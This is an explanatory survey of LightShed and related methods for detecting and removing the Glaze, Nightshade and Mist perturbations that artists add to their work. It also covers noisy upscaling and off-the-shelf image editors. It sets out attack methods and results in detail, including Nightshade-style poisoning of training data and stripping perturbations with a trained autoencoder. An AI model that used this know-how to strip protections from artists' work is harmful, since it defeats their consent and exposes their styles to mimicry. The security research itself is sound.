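# LightShed and the removal of Glaze and Nightshade protection from artworks

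## How Glaze and Nightshade work, and the first attempts to undo them

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs from the University of Chicago that make small changes to a digital artwork so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong thing. In 2025 a team from the University of Cambridge, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio presented LightShed, a tool that detects images with these changes and removes the changes. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no unprotected ones. Artists who rely on either program to protect work they post online may therefore still have it used for training.

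Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures scraped from the web, including copyrighted art. Anyone who downloads such a model can also fine-tune it by training it further on a small set of images. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, report that copying an artist this way takes about 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The fine-tuned model then produces new pictures in the artist's style whenever a prompt includes the artist's name, which is called style mimicry. Artists cannot easily avoid it by staying offline, because over 95% of those the Chicago team surveyed post their work on the internet, and many find their commissions there.

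### Small changes to pixels, large changes in features

Stable Diffusion uses an encoder to compress each picture into a much shorter list of numbers, which gives the picture's position in what is called feature space. A second network, the denoiser, trains on these lists instead of the pixels. It learns to produce similar lists from random noise, guided by a caption, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. If the encoder misrepresents a painting, the error therefore affects what the denoiser learns.

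A change that a person barely sees can shift that output a long way, because tiny changes to many values can add up. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 values. Suppose one feature were simply a weighted sum of them. Random noise, which nudges each value slightly up or down, would mostly cancel out in the sum. But if each nudge had the same sign as its value's weight, every nudge would raise the sum, and the feature would move up to 900 times as far as under random noise of the same size. Real encoders are more complicated, but for small changes to any given image they behave enough like a weighted sum for this method to work. Software can compute which way to nudge each value, make a small change, and repeat.

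Such protective perturbations already existed for photographs of faces, where they mislead recognition systems, but they worked poorly on art. A face recognition model's features record little beyond identity, whereas an image generator has to rebuild the whole picture from its features, so they also record objects, positions and colours. A perturbation that shifts all of these features at once has most of its effect on ones unrelated to style. When the Chicago team tried two of the face tools on paintings, the tools failed even at strengths that left obvious marks.

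### Glaze

Glaze avoids this problem by perturbing the artwork toward a target image that differs from the original in style and little else. It does this in three steps.

1. It chooses a target style. The program computes the average position in feature space of the artist's own pictures and of each candidate style, ranks the candidates by distance, and picks one at random from between the 50th and the 75th percentile. The target is therefore clearly different from the artist's style without being the most remote one available.
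2. It makes a restyled copy of each artwork, with the same subject and layout but in the target style, say that of Van Gogh. An ordinary image generator can do this.
3. It searches for a perturbation that brings the features of the original as close as possible to those of the restyled copy, while the visible change stays under a limit.

The third step is an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta_x}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta_x),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad |\delta_x| < p$$

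Here $x$ is the original artwork, $\delta_x$ is the perturbation that Glaze adds to it, $T$ is the target style, and $\Omega(x,T)$ is the copy of $x$ restyled in $T$. $\Phi$ is the part of the generator that extracts features from a picture, and $\mathrm{Dist}$ measures the distance between two sets of features. $|\delta_x|$ is the visible change, and $p$ is its upper limit. Glaze minimises the distance between the features of the perturbed artwork and those of the restyled copy, which moves the perturbed artwork's features away from those of the original.

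Glaze measures visible change with LPIPS, a metric that compares two images through the internal features of a neural network and matches human judgement better than counting pixel differences does. The limit is soft: Glaze adds a penalty to the objective once LPIPS exceeds $p$. A change that looks small to the eye can therefore still alter individual pixels a great deal. In *Rethinking the Invisible Protection against Unauthorized Image Usage in Stable Diffusion*, An, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared 24 pairs of original and Glaze-protected images and found that the largest change to any one value averaged 174 on a scale of 255.

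A model fine-tuned on protected pictures associates the artist's name with a blend of the real style and the target. Even a slight blend can be useless to a forger, because Van Gogh-style oil brushstrokes spoil a realistic portrait. At $p=0.05$, 92% of surveyed artists were willing to post their protected pictures. Artists judged the protection successful in 93.3% of ratings at this setting, compared with 4.6% for mimicry of unprotected work. The success rate was still 87.2% when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were protected. Poor image quality counted as success in these ratings, which matters when comparing them with later studies.

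### Nightshade and the second threat

Unlike Glaze, which hides a style, Nightshade corrupts a concept through data poisoning, the placing of altered examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) observed in *Nightshade* that a huge training set contains relatively few pictures of any one thing, so an attacker has to outweigh only the pictures of one concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used set of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of concepts each appear in under 0.04% of the captions.

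The crude way to do so is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. With 1,000 such pairs the Chicago team made several generators draw the wrong thing more than 90% of the time, but any filter that compares captions with images would catch them. Nightshade keeps the captions truthful. To poison "dog" with "cat", it selects captions that centre on dogs, along with the real dog photographs that belong to them. It then asks a generator for "a photo of cat" to obtain typical cat images, which serve as anchors. Finally it perturbs each dog photograph towards an anchor:

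$$\min_{\delta}\ D\big(F(x_t+\delta),\ F(x^a)\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\| < p$$

Here $x_t$ is the natural photograph that matches caption $t$, $x^a$ is the anchor image, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $F$ is the feature extractor, $D$ is a distance in feature space, and $p$ is again the limit on visible change, which the team set at 0.07 on the LPIPS scale. The formula has the same form as in Glaze, but the target is now an image of a different concept. For example, a person sees a dog with a caption about a dog, while the model trains on features close to those of a cat.

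Because the anchors are all typical and consistent with one another, each poisoned image affects the model more than a natural one does. Fifty poisoned images gave a success rate of 70 to 80%, and about 100 were enough to make the destination concept plainly visible in the output. Poisoning "fantasy art" also affected related prompts such as "dragon."

These numbers come from small training runs, either a model trained from scratch on 1 million images or an existing one updated with 100,000. In the run from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed grew in proportion to the clean data, at about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. Dogs account for roughly 0.1% of training images. If the 2% rule held for a model trained from scratch on all 600 million images of LAION-Aesthetic, poisoning "dog" would take at least 12,000 images, far too many for one artist but feasible for a large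 community of artists.

The two programs address different threats. Glaze is meant to stop someone from fine-tuning a private copy of a model on 10 to 20 works by one artist, and it assumes that most of those works carry the perturbation. Nightshade is aimed at companies that scrape images for large-scale training and ignore requests to leave them out. A few poisoned images among very many can degrade the model for all its users, and the Chicago team proposed this as a deterrent. Removing either protection harms the artist, because removing Glaze exposes a personal style to imitation and removing Nightshade weakens the deterrent against scraping.

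Later tests often include a third tool, Mist (Liang and Wu, 2023). Its perturbation is designed both to pull the encoder's output towards a fixed target image and to increase the denoiser's errors. Models fine-tuned on Mist-protected paintings tend to produce chaotic pictures overlaid with a repeating pattern.

### IMPRESS and INSIGHT

The first method built specifically to remove such protection appeared within months of Glaze. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, noticed that the perturbation gives itself away when a generator reconstructs the image. An unprotected painting that passes through encoder and decoder comes out nearly unchanged. A Monet under Glaze comes out looking partly Cubist, since that is where its features lie. IMPRESS searches for a nearby image that survives the round trip:

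$$\min_{x_{\text{pur}}}\ \|x_{\text{pur}} - \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{pur}}))\|_2^2 + \alpha\cdot\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x_{\text{pur}},x_{\text{ptb}})-\Delta_L,\,0\big)$$

Here, $x_{\text{ptb}}$ is the protected image, $x_{\text{pur}}$ is the purified image, and $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{D}$ are the encoder and decoder. The first term favours a purified image that is consistent with its reconstruction. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises visible differences from the protected image that exceed $\Delta_L$.

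To test IMPRESS, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 24 works per artist and had a classifier predict the genre of the output. The artist's genre was among the top three predictions for 90.8% of images when the models were trained on clean art, 42.5% on protected art and 87.0% on purified art. They also tried to harden Glaze by adding the consistency term to its objective, but IMPRESS still brought the score back to 81.9%. They suspected that the two aims conflict, because a perturbation can hardly mislead the encoder without also changing the reconstruction.

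These figures warrant caution because the team used its own reimplementation of Glaze, and 42.5% is a weak starting point. On a very similar measure, the original Glaze paper reported that only about 4% of images kept the right genre. Many of the test artists were also historical painters whose styles the generator had already learned, which was one of the points the Glaze team raised in reply.

IMPRESS also failed against Mist, which causes a smaller mismatch between an image and its reconstruction. An and colleagues at Purdue University found that the search for consistency then tends to add more Mist-like noise instead of removing it. Their own method, INSIGHT, uses a photograph of the protected picture as a reference, because a camera records roughly what a person would see and loses part of the fine perturbation. Training on the photographs alone helped, but traces of the Mist pattern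 remained. INSIGHT therefore adjusts the protected image so that its features in the encoder and the denoiser move towards those of the photograph and away from those of the protected version. It also keeps the IMPRESS consistency term.

For seven artists from WikiArt, a public collection of paintings, protection cut genre accuracy from about 90% to an average of 35%. Cropping and resizing the images, the best of the simple remedies, restored it to 59%, while INSIGHT restored it to just over 80%. Against Mist, accuracy after INSIGHT was about seven times that after IMPRESS. An and colleagues also surveyed people, who mostly preferred INSIGHT's results, but each questionnaire had six questions and sometimes only four respondents. Neither study could show how well removal works for a living artist whose work the generator was not trained on.

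### Noisy upscaling

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, set out to close that gap in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They used mostly tools that anyone can download. Their most effective method, noisy upscaling, adds a little random noise to the protected picture and then runs an upscaler, a model that enlarges images and fills in detail. Neither step does much alone, because noise leaves the perturbation in place and plain upscaling roughly preserves it. But this upscaler was trained on noisy images, so it removes the perturbation along with the added noise.

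The Glaze paper had tested a similar method and reported that protection held in more than 85% of ratings. In that test, the forger degraded the training images with noise or compression, then used a denoiser or upscaler to repair the generated pictures. Hönig and colleagues instead cleaned the images before training.

They compared noisy upscaling with three other methods: noise alone; DiffPure, which partly noises an image and lets a generator restore it; and an extended version of IMPRESS. They tested each method against Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, a tool meant to prevent fake pictures of a person. The test covered five historical and five contemporary artists, with 18 training images each and 10 prompts. For every prompt, five paid online annotators saw two generated pictures side by side, one from a model trained on art that had been protected and then treated, the other from a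 model trained on the unprotected originals. The annotators chose the picture with better quality and, separately, the one closer to the artist's style. A score of 50% means the annotators could not tell the two apart, and a score near zero means the protection worked.

| Share preferring mimicry from protected art (quality / style) | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 22.2% / 30.8% | 9.0% / 19.4% | 11.6% / 21.8% |
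| Noise alone | 29.6% / 35.4% | 21.0% / 35.4% | 20.6% / 31.2% |
| DiffPure | 32.0% / 37.6% | 35.8% / 37.4% | 26.6% / 31.0% |
| Extended IMPRESS | 35.4% / 27.8% | 37.4% / 31.6% | 32.2% / 28.6% |
| Noisy upscaling | 39.4% / 41.6% | 42.8% / 44.2% | 45.0% / 44.0% |
| Best of the four | 56.6% / 51.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% | 56.6% / 52.4% |

Noisy upscaling undid most, but not all, of the protection. For Glaze, annotators still preferred the quality of the picture from unprotected art about three times in five. The last row passes 50%, but it somewhat overstates the forger's success because it compares the best-rated of four attempts for each prompt with a single attempt from unprotected art. But a real forger could also try four methods and keep the best result.

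The top row, where no removal was attempted, is perhaps more worrying for users of Glaze. Annotators preferred the pictures from protected art in 22 to 31% of comparisons, while Hönig and colleagues calculated from the original Glaze evaluation that the figure should be at most 10%. They traced the difference to the forger's fine-tuning script, which an artist can't control. Theirs was a standard one from the software platform Hugging Face, and it noticeably weakened the protection.

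Noisy upscaling scored about the same for historical artists (42.2%) as for contemporary ones (43.5%), which answered a question earlier studies had left open. Results varied much more from one artist to the next. Against Glaze, noisy upscaling's quality score was 56% for Edward Hopper and 12% for one contemporary artist, whose style the model copied poorly even from clean images.

The judges were lay people, because most of the artists the group approached were reluctant to join a study that might discredit the tools. The Glaze ratings came from artists, who were also answering a different question, whether protection had succeeded at all. These differences surely explain some of the gap between the two sets of results. Hönig and colleagues replied that lay people are the potential customers, so an artist can already lose work to a copy that satisfies them.

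The study used Glaze 1.1.1. When version 2.0 came out, the group repeated part of the experiment with one artist and found noisy upscaling as effective as before. The Glaze team then released version 2.1 with these attacks in mind. The weakness extended beyond the three tools. *CopyrightMeter* (2024), a benchmark, tested 17 protection methods for text-to-image models against a common set of attacks and found that only one withstood them.

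## How LightShed detects and removes the perturbations

LightShed learns what the perturbation looks like and subtracts it, whereas the removal methods described so far push a protected picture back towards what a generator, a camera or an upscaler would produce. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, worked on it during an internship in Darmstadt, with Sasha Behrouzi, Phillip Rieger and Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi there and Murtuza Jadliwala in San Antonio. They presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in Seattle in August 2025. The Chicago team had published Glaze at the same conference two years earlier.

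The method depends on Glaze and Nightshade being available to anyone. A University of Cambridge announcement put their combined downloads at almost nine million. An attacker can run the tools on any collection of unprotected pictures to produce as many pairs of clean and protected images as time and computing power allow. Foerster and colleagues used examples made this way to model the "fingerprints" that the tools leave. The attacker needs neither the artist's original nor the tools' source code. Keeping the tools secret would prevent the attack, but artists could not use them. If the Chicago team changes a tool, the attacker can run the new version and train again on the results.

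### Training on pairs

An attacker who has both the clean and protected versions of an image can calculate the perturbation exactly by subtracting the clean version from the protected one, pixel by pixel. The attacker can then use such pairs to train a neural network to predict the perturbation from the protected image alone.

LightShed uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a smaller set of numbers and builds an output from them. Autoencoders usually learn to reproduce their input, but this one learns to discard the picture and output only the perturbation that the protection tool added. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, the team trained it on clean and protected versions of the same images. For a clean image, the correct output is a blank map.

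After training, LightShed handles a new image in three steps.

1. The autoencoder estimates the perturbation. The estimate, written $\hat{\delta}$, is a map of the same size as the image.
2. The program computes the entropy of this map, a measure of how varied its values are, and flags the image as protected if the entropy exceeds a threshold.
3. If it flags the image, it subtracts the map:

$$x_{\text{pur}} = x_{\text{ptb}} - \hat{\delta}$$

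Suppose Nightshade raised a pixel value from 120 in the original to 131 in the protected image $x_{\text{ptb}}$. If the autoencoder estimates the change at 10, subtracting that estimate gives 121 in the purified image $x_{\text{pur}}$, which is 1 above the original value.

LightShed's autoencoder estimates the perturbation rather than redrawing the whole painting, which would probably lose some brushwork in the compression. The compression therefore affects only the estimate, and wherever the estimate is zero, the painting stays exactly as it was. LightShed also needs only one pass through a network for each image, while IMPRESS runs a separate search for each one, a difference that matters to a company with millions of scraped files.

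LightShed reverse engineers the perturbations during training, which has to come before detection and removal. It does not study each suspicious image afresh, although the project page could suggest this by listing the steps as detection, reverse engineering and removal.

### Low entropy and high entropy

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a value is. For a map of pixel values it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

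where $p_i$ is the share of pixels that have the value $i$. A blank map has an entropy of 0, because every pixel is the same. A map in which four values are equally common has an entropy of 2 bits. With 256 possible values, the maximum is 8 bits.

LightShed flags an image when its estimate of the perturbation has high entropy. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, write that it also relies on perturbations having lower entropy than the images they alter. These statements are consistent because they compare the perturbation with different things. A perturbation is simpler and more regular than a painting, which contains a wide range of values in irregular arrangements, so a network can learn to reproduce the perturbation from a compressed form. But even a simple perturbation has high entropy compared with the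 estimate for a clean image, which should be almost blank.

The threshold, about 0.07, is so low that LightShed in effect checks whether the autoencoder has found anything at all. For example, if a map is blank except for some pixels that all share one other value, its entropy, measured in bits, exceeds 0.07 once those pixels make up a little over 0.8% of the map.

The formula also does not depend on where the values lie, so shuffling a map's pixels would leave its entropy unchanged. When Martin and colleagues call perturbations "low-entropy", they also mean that the patterns are regular and compressible, which the formula does not measure.

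### Detection

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed flagged 99.98% of images protected with Nightshade (the true positive rate) and passed 100% of unprotected images (the true negative rate). In their announcements, the universities call the first figure "accuracy", which normally means the share of all images, protected and unprotected, that are classified correctly.

Suppose a company scrapes 1,000,000 images, of which 10,000 carry Nightshade. At these rates, LightShed would flag 9,998 of the protected images, miss 2, and flag none of the 990,000 clean ones. Because clean images are so much more numerous, even a 1% false alarm rate would mean 9,900 wrongly flagged images, about as many as the correctly flagged ones.

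No finite test can show that a detector never raises a false alarm. If it raises none on $n$ clean images, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. A true positive rate of 99.98% suggests a test on at least 4,000 or so protected images, since a single miss among fewer would give a lower figure. If the test also included 4,000 clean images, the true false alarm rate could be up to 0.075%, or about 740 of the 990,000 clean pictures in the example. A scraper could easily tolerate that rate. However, the clean images in a test may not resemble what a scraper finds on the web, which includes grainy scans and noisy photographs.

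Foerster and colleagues also tested LightShed against other popular tools, including Glaze, and found that a single model can recognise images protected by different tools. A scraper therefore does not need to know which tool an artist used.

### Removal

Removing a perturbation takes more accuracy than detecting it, because the autoencoder must estimate the perturbation closely enough that a generator trained on the purified image learns what it would have learned from the original. If subtraction leaves a tenth of the perturbation in place, a feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values still shifts a tenth as far as it would under the full perturbation. Whether that is enough to spoil the training depends on the generator and on how many such images it is trained on.

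Removal therefore needs its own measure. One option is to compare the purified image with the original. A more informative test is to train a generator on purified images and judge its output, as Hönig and colleagues did for noisy upscaling. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed effectively removes Nightshade's perturbations. The announcements mention this in the same sentence as the 99.98% figure, but that figure is not the share of images LightShed cleaned successfully, and they give no number for removal.

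Martin and colleagues summarise the LightShed results, writing that it closely reconstructs the perturbations from several families of tools, even when an artist has combined two protections or someone has moderately processed the image afterwards. However, in a user study on Mist, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary image-editing models did significantly better than LightShed (*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*).

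If a company detects Nightshade-protected images and leaves them out of its training data, it does what the artist wanted in the first place, although the images no longer damage its model. The artist loses more if the company removes the perturbations and trains on the images.

### Why the perturbations are recognisable

Perturbations differ from picture to picture, but Foerster told Fast Company Middle East that "it's still the same process that is applied." Nightshade, for instance, uses the same kind of optimisation on every image. Martin, Chan and Ma, at the University of California, Davis, looked for the patterns this leaves in the perturbations. They took nine pictures in different styles and made four versions of each: clean, with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze. They ran all 36 images through LightShed, without training it further or adjusting its threshold,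 and recorded what happened inside the network.

In a plot of the network's internal representations, the four versions of each picture (clean, Glaze, Nightshade, and both protections) stayed close together, so protection had shifted the image only slightly. Within each group, the clean and Nightshade versions were separate from each other, while the Glaze version overlapped with the one that had both protections. The tool applied last seems to determine an image's position within its group.

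The encoder responded most strongly to protection in its second and especially its third layer, where a few channels reacted much more than the rest. Many channels in the fourth and fifth layers barely responded. Early layers in such networks typically detect edges and fine detail, while deep layers detect larger structures. LightShed therefore appears to rely on traces that resemble texture, which are more complex than single edges but much simpler than whole objects.

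Martin and colleagues also argue that the perturbations follow the content of the picture. They used Fourier analysis, which splits an image into waves of different directions and degrees of fineness. In pictures of a hand, a cube and a tent, they found that the perturbations lined up with directions already prominent in the picture's edges and shading. Glaze raised the spectrum fairly smoothly, while Nightshade added more at the coarse and fine ends. A network could plausibly learn such a regular relation, though its generality cannot be judged from a few examples.

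Martin and colleagues' other test of this point is weaker. They blacked out one patch of the clean image at a time and measured how much the result differed from the protected image. But blacking out a bright patch produces a large difference whatever the perturbation is, so the maps partly show where the picture is bright. They acknowledge that lighting dominated the maps for smooth objects.

### Faint and unfamiliar patterns

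To see what LightShed responds to, the Davis team also made 288 test images from one clean picture. They used every combination of six kinds of noise, eight strengths, and six masks, which determine where the noise appears. Three kinds of noise came from the protection tools and three were random.

| Noise added to the clean picture | Average entropy of LightShed's estimate | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
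| From Glaze | 0.908 | 24 of 48 (50.0%) |
| From Nightshade | 1.271 | 45 of 48 (93.8%) |
| From Nightshade followed by Glaze | 2.460 | 48 of 48 (100%) |
| Random | 2.418 | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Random, enlarged twofold | 0.164 | 20 of 48 (41.7%) |
| Random, enlarged fourfold | 0.002 | 0 of 48 (0%) |

The detection rates in the first three rows are for the artificial images. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, the later workshop version by Martin, Chan and Ma, makes this clearer than the 2025 preprint, which presents them as rates for the tools themselves and could lead a reader to conclude that LightShed misses half of all Glaze images. A mask had weakened the Glaze noise and covered parts of it, so these images did not contain the full perturbation that Glaze would compute for the picture. The 50% is therefore a poor guide to how often LightShed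 would detect a picture that an artist has run through Glaze, and the 93.8% does not contradict the 99.98% for Nightshade.

LightShed flagged every image that carried both Nightshade and Glaze noise, so combining the tools did not prevent detection. An artist may still want to apply Nightshade and then Glaze for protection against both threats, but the result gives no reason to expect Glaze to hide the Nightshade noise.

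LightShed flagged 37 of 48 images that had random noise but no protection. All 48 came from one picture, and some of the noise was strong, so the result does not give a false alarm rate for the web. But it suggests that the 100% true negative rate may not hold for grainy pictures. A false alarm does a scraper little harm, because subtracting LightShed's estimate of the perturbation from a noisy picture might only remove some of the noise.

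LightShed often missed faint patterns. At the lowest of the eight strengths, the average entropy was 0.048, below the threshold, and LightShed flagged 11 of 36 images. It flagged 26 at medium strength and 24 at the two highest strengths. Martin and colleagues suggest the number fell because very heavy noise starts to resemble artistic texture, but a difference of two images is too small to support that. An artist could in principle avoid detection by lowering the protection strength, but a weaker perturbation shifts a generator's features less.

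Enlarging random noise makes its grain coarser, and LightShed never detected noise enlarged to four times its original size. Martin and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's training on the patterns of Glaze and Nightshade, which coarse noise doesn't resemble. A new tool with a sufficiently different pattern might therefore get past an existing copy of LightShed, but only until someone retrained LightShed on image pairs made with the new tool. Coarse random noise doesn't protect an artwork by itself, because it doesn't steer a generator towards the wrong style or concept.

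Martin and colleagues then varied the noise at random from image to image to make it less predictable, using fine noise in detailed areas such as foliage and coarse noise in flat areas such as sky. LightShed detected these patterns less often than Nightshade's but more often than Glaze's. The team meant this as an experiment on detection, not as a protection tool. Fast Company Middle East reports that perturbations would have to be far more random to block a tool like LightShed, and that this could make the picture unrecognisable to people.

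### Purpose and release

The LightShed team describes its work as a warning. "Our work wasn't intended as a real attack," Rieger told Fast Company Middle East, adding that people should not trust the protection tools blindly and that less considerate attackers would not have told anyone. The team told the tools' makers about the weaknesses. Sadeghi said in the Cambridge announcement that the team aimed to work with other scientists and with artists on tools that can withstand capable opponents.

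The team has not released the code publicly. Researchers have to request it from Foerster by email, and the project page limits its use to research. The Davis group obtained access this way or a similar one. The restriction keeps a finished tool away from casual users, but it would probably not stop a company with machine learning staff, which could make its own image pairs with Glaze and Nightshade and train a similar network on them.

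## Removal with ordinary image-editing models, and attempts to harden the protection

People without access to LightShed may still be able to remove protection from artworks. In February 2026 Pleimling and colleagues, most of them at Virginia Tech, reported that ordinary image-to-image models can remove protective perturbations. These models alter a picture according to a text instruction. People use them to retouch photographs or change backgrounds, and they were not built to defeat protection. The paper, accepted at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, tests four open models (FLUX and three versions of Stable Diffusion) and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Unlike the LightShed team, Pleimling and colleagues released their code to everyone, after notifying the makers of the schemes they had defeated.

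### Why a general model removes perturbations

Most of these models compress the picture with an encoder, which can lose faint changes to pixels. The model then adds random noise to the compressed form and removes it step by step, so it redraws the fine detail instead of copying it. Because the model was trained on ordinary pictures, the new detail resembles what those pictures contain. Adding more noise destroys more of the perturbation but also changes the picture more. OpenAI has not published how GPT-4o works, so this explanation is partly a guess for that model.

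Compression can't fully explain the removal, because Glaze targets this kind of encoder, and an editing model with the same encoder might preserve the wrong features. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* that much of the effect comes from a mismatch between models. A perturbation computed for one model often has little effect on a model with a different architecture. If that second model is a generator rather than a classifier, it produces a clean copy of the picture instead of just a correct label. The forger can then use the copy with any model, including the one that the perturbation would have misled.

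### Six schemes, but not Glaze or Nightshade

Pleimling and colleagues ran eight case studies on six protection schemes. Three of them tested Mist, each with a different specialised removal method for comparison. The table gives one result per scheme and the model that produced it. Successful removal raises the score for UnGANable and Mist and lowers it for the others.

| Scheme | Purpose | Measure | Before removal | After removal |
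|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Blocking manipulation of faces | Reconstructed faces that match the person | 0% | 77.8% (Stable Diffusion 3) |
| PRC | Watermarking generated images | Watermarks detected | 100% | 25.8% (FLUX) |
| VINE | Watermarking existing images | Watermarks detected | 100% | 87.8% (FLUX) |
| Tree-Ring | Watermarking generated images | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68.1% (GPT-4o) |
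| SIREN | Tracing images used in fine-tuning | Successful traces | 100% | 1.6% (FLUX) |
| Mist | Blocking style mimicry | Correct style among top three guesses | 1.3% | 74.6% (FLUX) |

The two watermarks that held up best, VINE and Tree-Ring, were instead vulnerable to cropping. When the team trimmed 0.7% off VINE-watermarked images, detection fell to 6.6%, because much of the watermark lay along the edges. A specialised attack that used cropping did better against Tree-Ring than the general models did.

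The oldest model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was the weakest of the open models in all four tests that compared them. The ranking of the newer models varied from test to test, so the data only loosely support the team's claim that more capable models remove more protection.

Pleimling and colleagues did not test Glaze or Nightshade, so their result applies to those tools only by inference. The inference is fairly good for Glaze. Like Mist, Glaze misleads the encoder, and noisy upscaling, which also redraws a picture from noise, had already weakened it. But Glaze can alter single pixels far more than Mist does, so a light redraw might leave more of its changes in place. The inference is weaker for Nightshade because the Mist tests measured what a model learns from a few pictures, while Nightshade works by poisoning a large training set.

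### Van Gogh paintings and cats

To compare FLUX with INSIGHT, the team cleaned 19 Mist-protected Van Gogh paintings from the INSIGHT study with each method and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. A classifier then chose among 40 styles for each generated picture. The right style was among its top three predictions for 1.3% of pictures with protection intact, 48.2% after INSIGHT and 74.6% after FLUX.

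Even after FLUX, the classifier's first guess was the right style for only 4.1% of pictures. This low score is hard to interpret because the correct label, "post impressionism", covers many painters besides Van Gogh, and the team gives no score for a model trained on the unprotected paintings. The shortfall could come from leftover protection, the classifier, or both. FLUX clearly beat INSIGHT here, but how close it came to full removal is unknown, and a test on one very famous painter is weak evidence about living artists.

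The comparison with LightShed and noisy upscaling used cat pictures, as Mist's own evaluation did. The team protected 100 pictures with Mist and cleaned them with each method. It then applied textual inversion, which finds a new "word" that makes the generator produce similar images, without changing the generator itself. Paid online participants, 15 in one study and 6 in another, compared pairs of generated pictures, and three people judged each pair.

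In 87 to 100% of pairs, participants thought cats generated from pictures cleaned with GPT-4o matched the description better than those from LightShed or noisy upscaling. They even preferred the GPT-4o cats to cats generated from unprotected pictures in more than 80% of pairs. This suggests that GPT-4o improves pictures as well as cleaning them, which may not help a forger, who wants the artist's brushwork unchanged.

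Participants preferred the pictures from clean originals to LightShed's in over 85% of pairs, on both quality and content, and Pleimling and colleagues concluded that LightShed fails to remove Mist effectively. This result is hard to reconcile with the LightShed paper, whose own evaluation included Mist, and with the favourable summary by Martin and colleagues. Unfamiliarity with the method probably does not explain the difference, because Pleimling's team used the LightShed team's own trained network and Murtuza Jadliwala is an author of both papers. This overlap also means that the test is not fully independent.

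The test set-up may explain part of the gap. The cat pictures measured 256 by 256 pixels, and the team reduced LightShed's output from its usual 512 by 512 to match. It gave FLUX and GPT-4o enlarged copies. LightShed responds to fine texture and tends to miss coarse noise, so the change of scale could well have made it less effective. The test also used the latest version of Mist, which may differ from the one LightShed was trained on. An attacker could fix either problem by training LightShed on new pairs.

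A more basic problem is that Mist hardly worked in this experiment. Participants saw more noise in every picture generated from Mist-protected cats without removal, but these pictures did not differ significantly from those made from clean originals in artefacts, detail, fit to the description or realism. Removal methods therefore had little damage to repair, and LightShed's poor scores may mean that it added damage of its own. The study provides little evidence about how well LightShed restores pictures that a tool has effectively protected. With only about 20 pairs per comparison, it could also have missed moderate differences.

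### Purify once, edit freely

In a larger study that appeared in March 2026, Zhao and colleagues used 2,100 editing tasks in which a model repaints part of a picture to match a text prompt. The pictures showed portraits, objects and animals, and the study covered six protection methods: PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist, SDS, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint. It also left out Glaze and Nightshade, although PhotoGuard attacks the encoder much as Glaze does.

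Their better removal method, EditorClean, is a version of FLUX briefly trained further on about 2,000 ordinary pictures and noisy copies of them. It is therefore not quite an off-the-shelf model, but its training used no protected pictures, which LightShed's training requires.

The team compared each edit with the same edit of the unprotected original. One measure was PSNR, a logarithmic score in decibels (dB), where a gain of 3 dB halves the squared error. EditorClean raised PSNR by roughly 3 to 5.5 dB, depending on the protection. For AdvPaint, it rose from 13.8 to 19.4 dB. Unprotected pictures scored only 19.6 dB after passing through EditorClean, so almost none of AdvPaint's effect remained. IMPRESS, the early method based on reconstruction, often made the edits worse than they were without treatment.

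A smaller test on three artists is more relevant to Glaze users. When a generator learned from pictures protected by Mist, a classifier recognised the artist's style in 0.7% of the generated pictures. This rose to 90.3% when the protected pictures were first compressed as JPEGs and to 99.3% when they were cleaned with EditorClean, compared with 99.7% for a generator that learned from the originals. The perturbations were half as strong as those in the editing tests, which made removal easier. The difference between 99.3% here and 4.1% in the Van Gogh test also shows how much such scores depend on the choice of artists, labels and protection strength.

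Zhao and colleagues then gave protected pictures to five current editing systems, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, without cleaning them first. All five edited the pictures about as well as clean ones, though the team showed only a handful of examples and reported no score. The perturbations had been computed for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The team recomputed three of them for Step1X-Edit, a newer model with a different architecture, and these disrupted its edits too, until EditorClean removed them. Protection can therefore work against newer models, but the picture's owner has to guess which model a stranger will use.

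*StyleGuard* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about protection, tested Glaze directly as one of its comparisons, using 40 artists from WikiArt. It measured precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of those from a model trained on clean art. Precision was 0.60 without protection, 0.15 with Glaze, and 0.60 again after noisy upscaling, so by this measure upscaling removed Glaze's whole effect. But most of the effect remained on FID, a distance between two sets of images, which was 234 for unprotected art, 334 with Glaze, and 313 after upscaling. FID is unreliable for sets of only 100 images, as here, so precision may be the better guide, but the disagreement is a reason not to call the removal complete.

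### Putting the removal method inside the protection

An obvious response is to design the perturbation to survive a known removal method, an approach called attack-aware protection. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with two of their six schemes.

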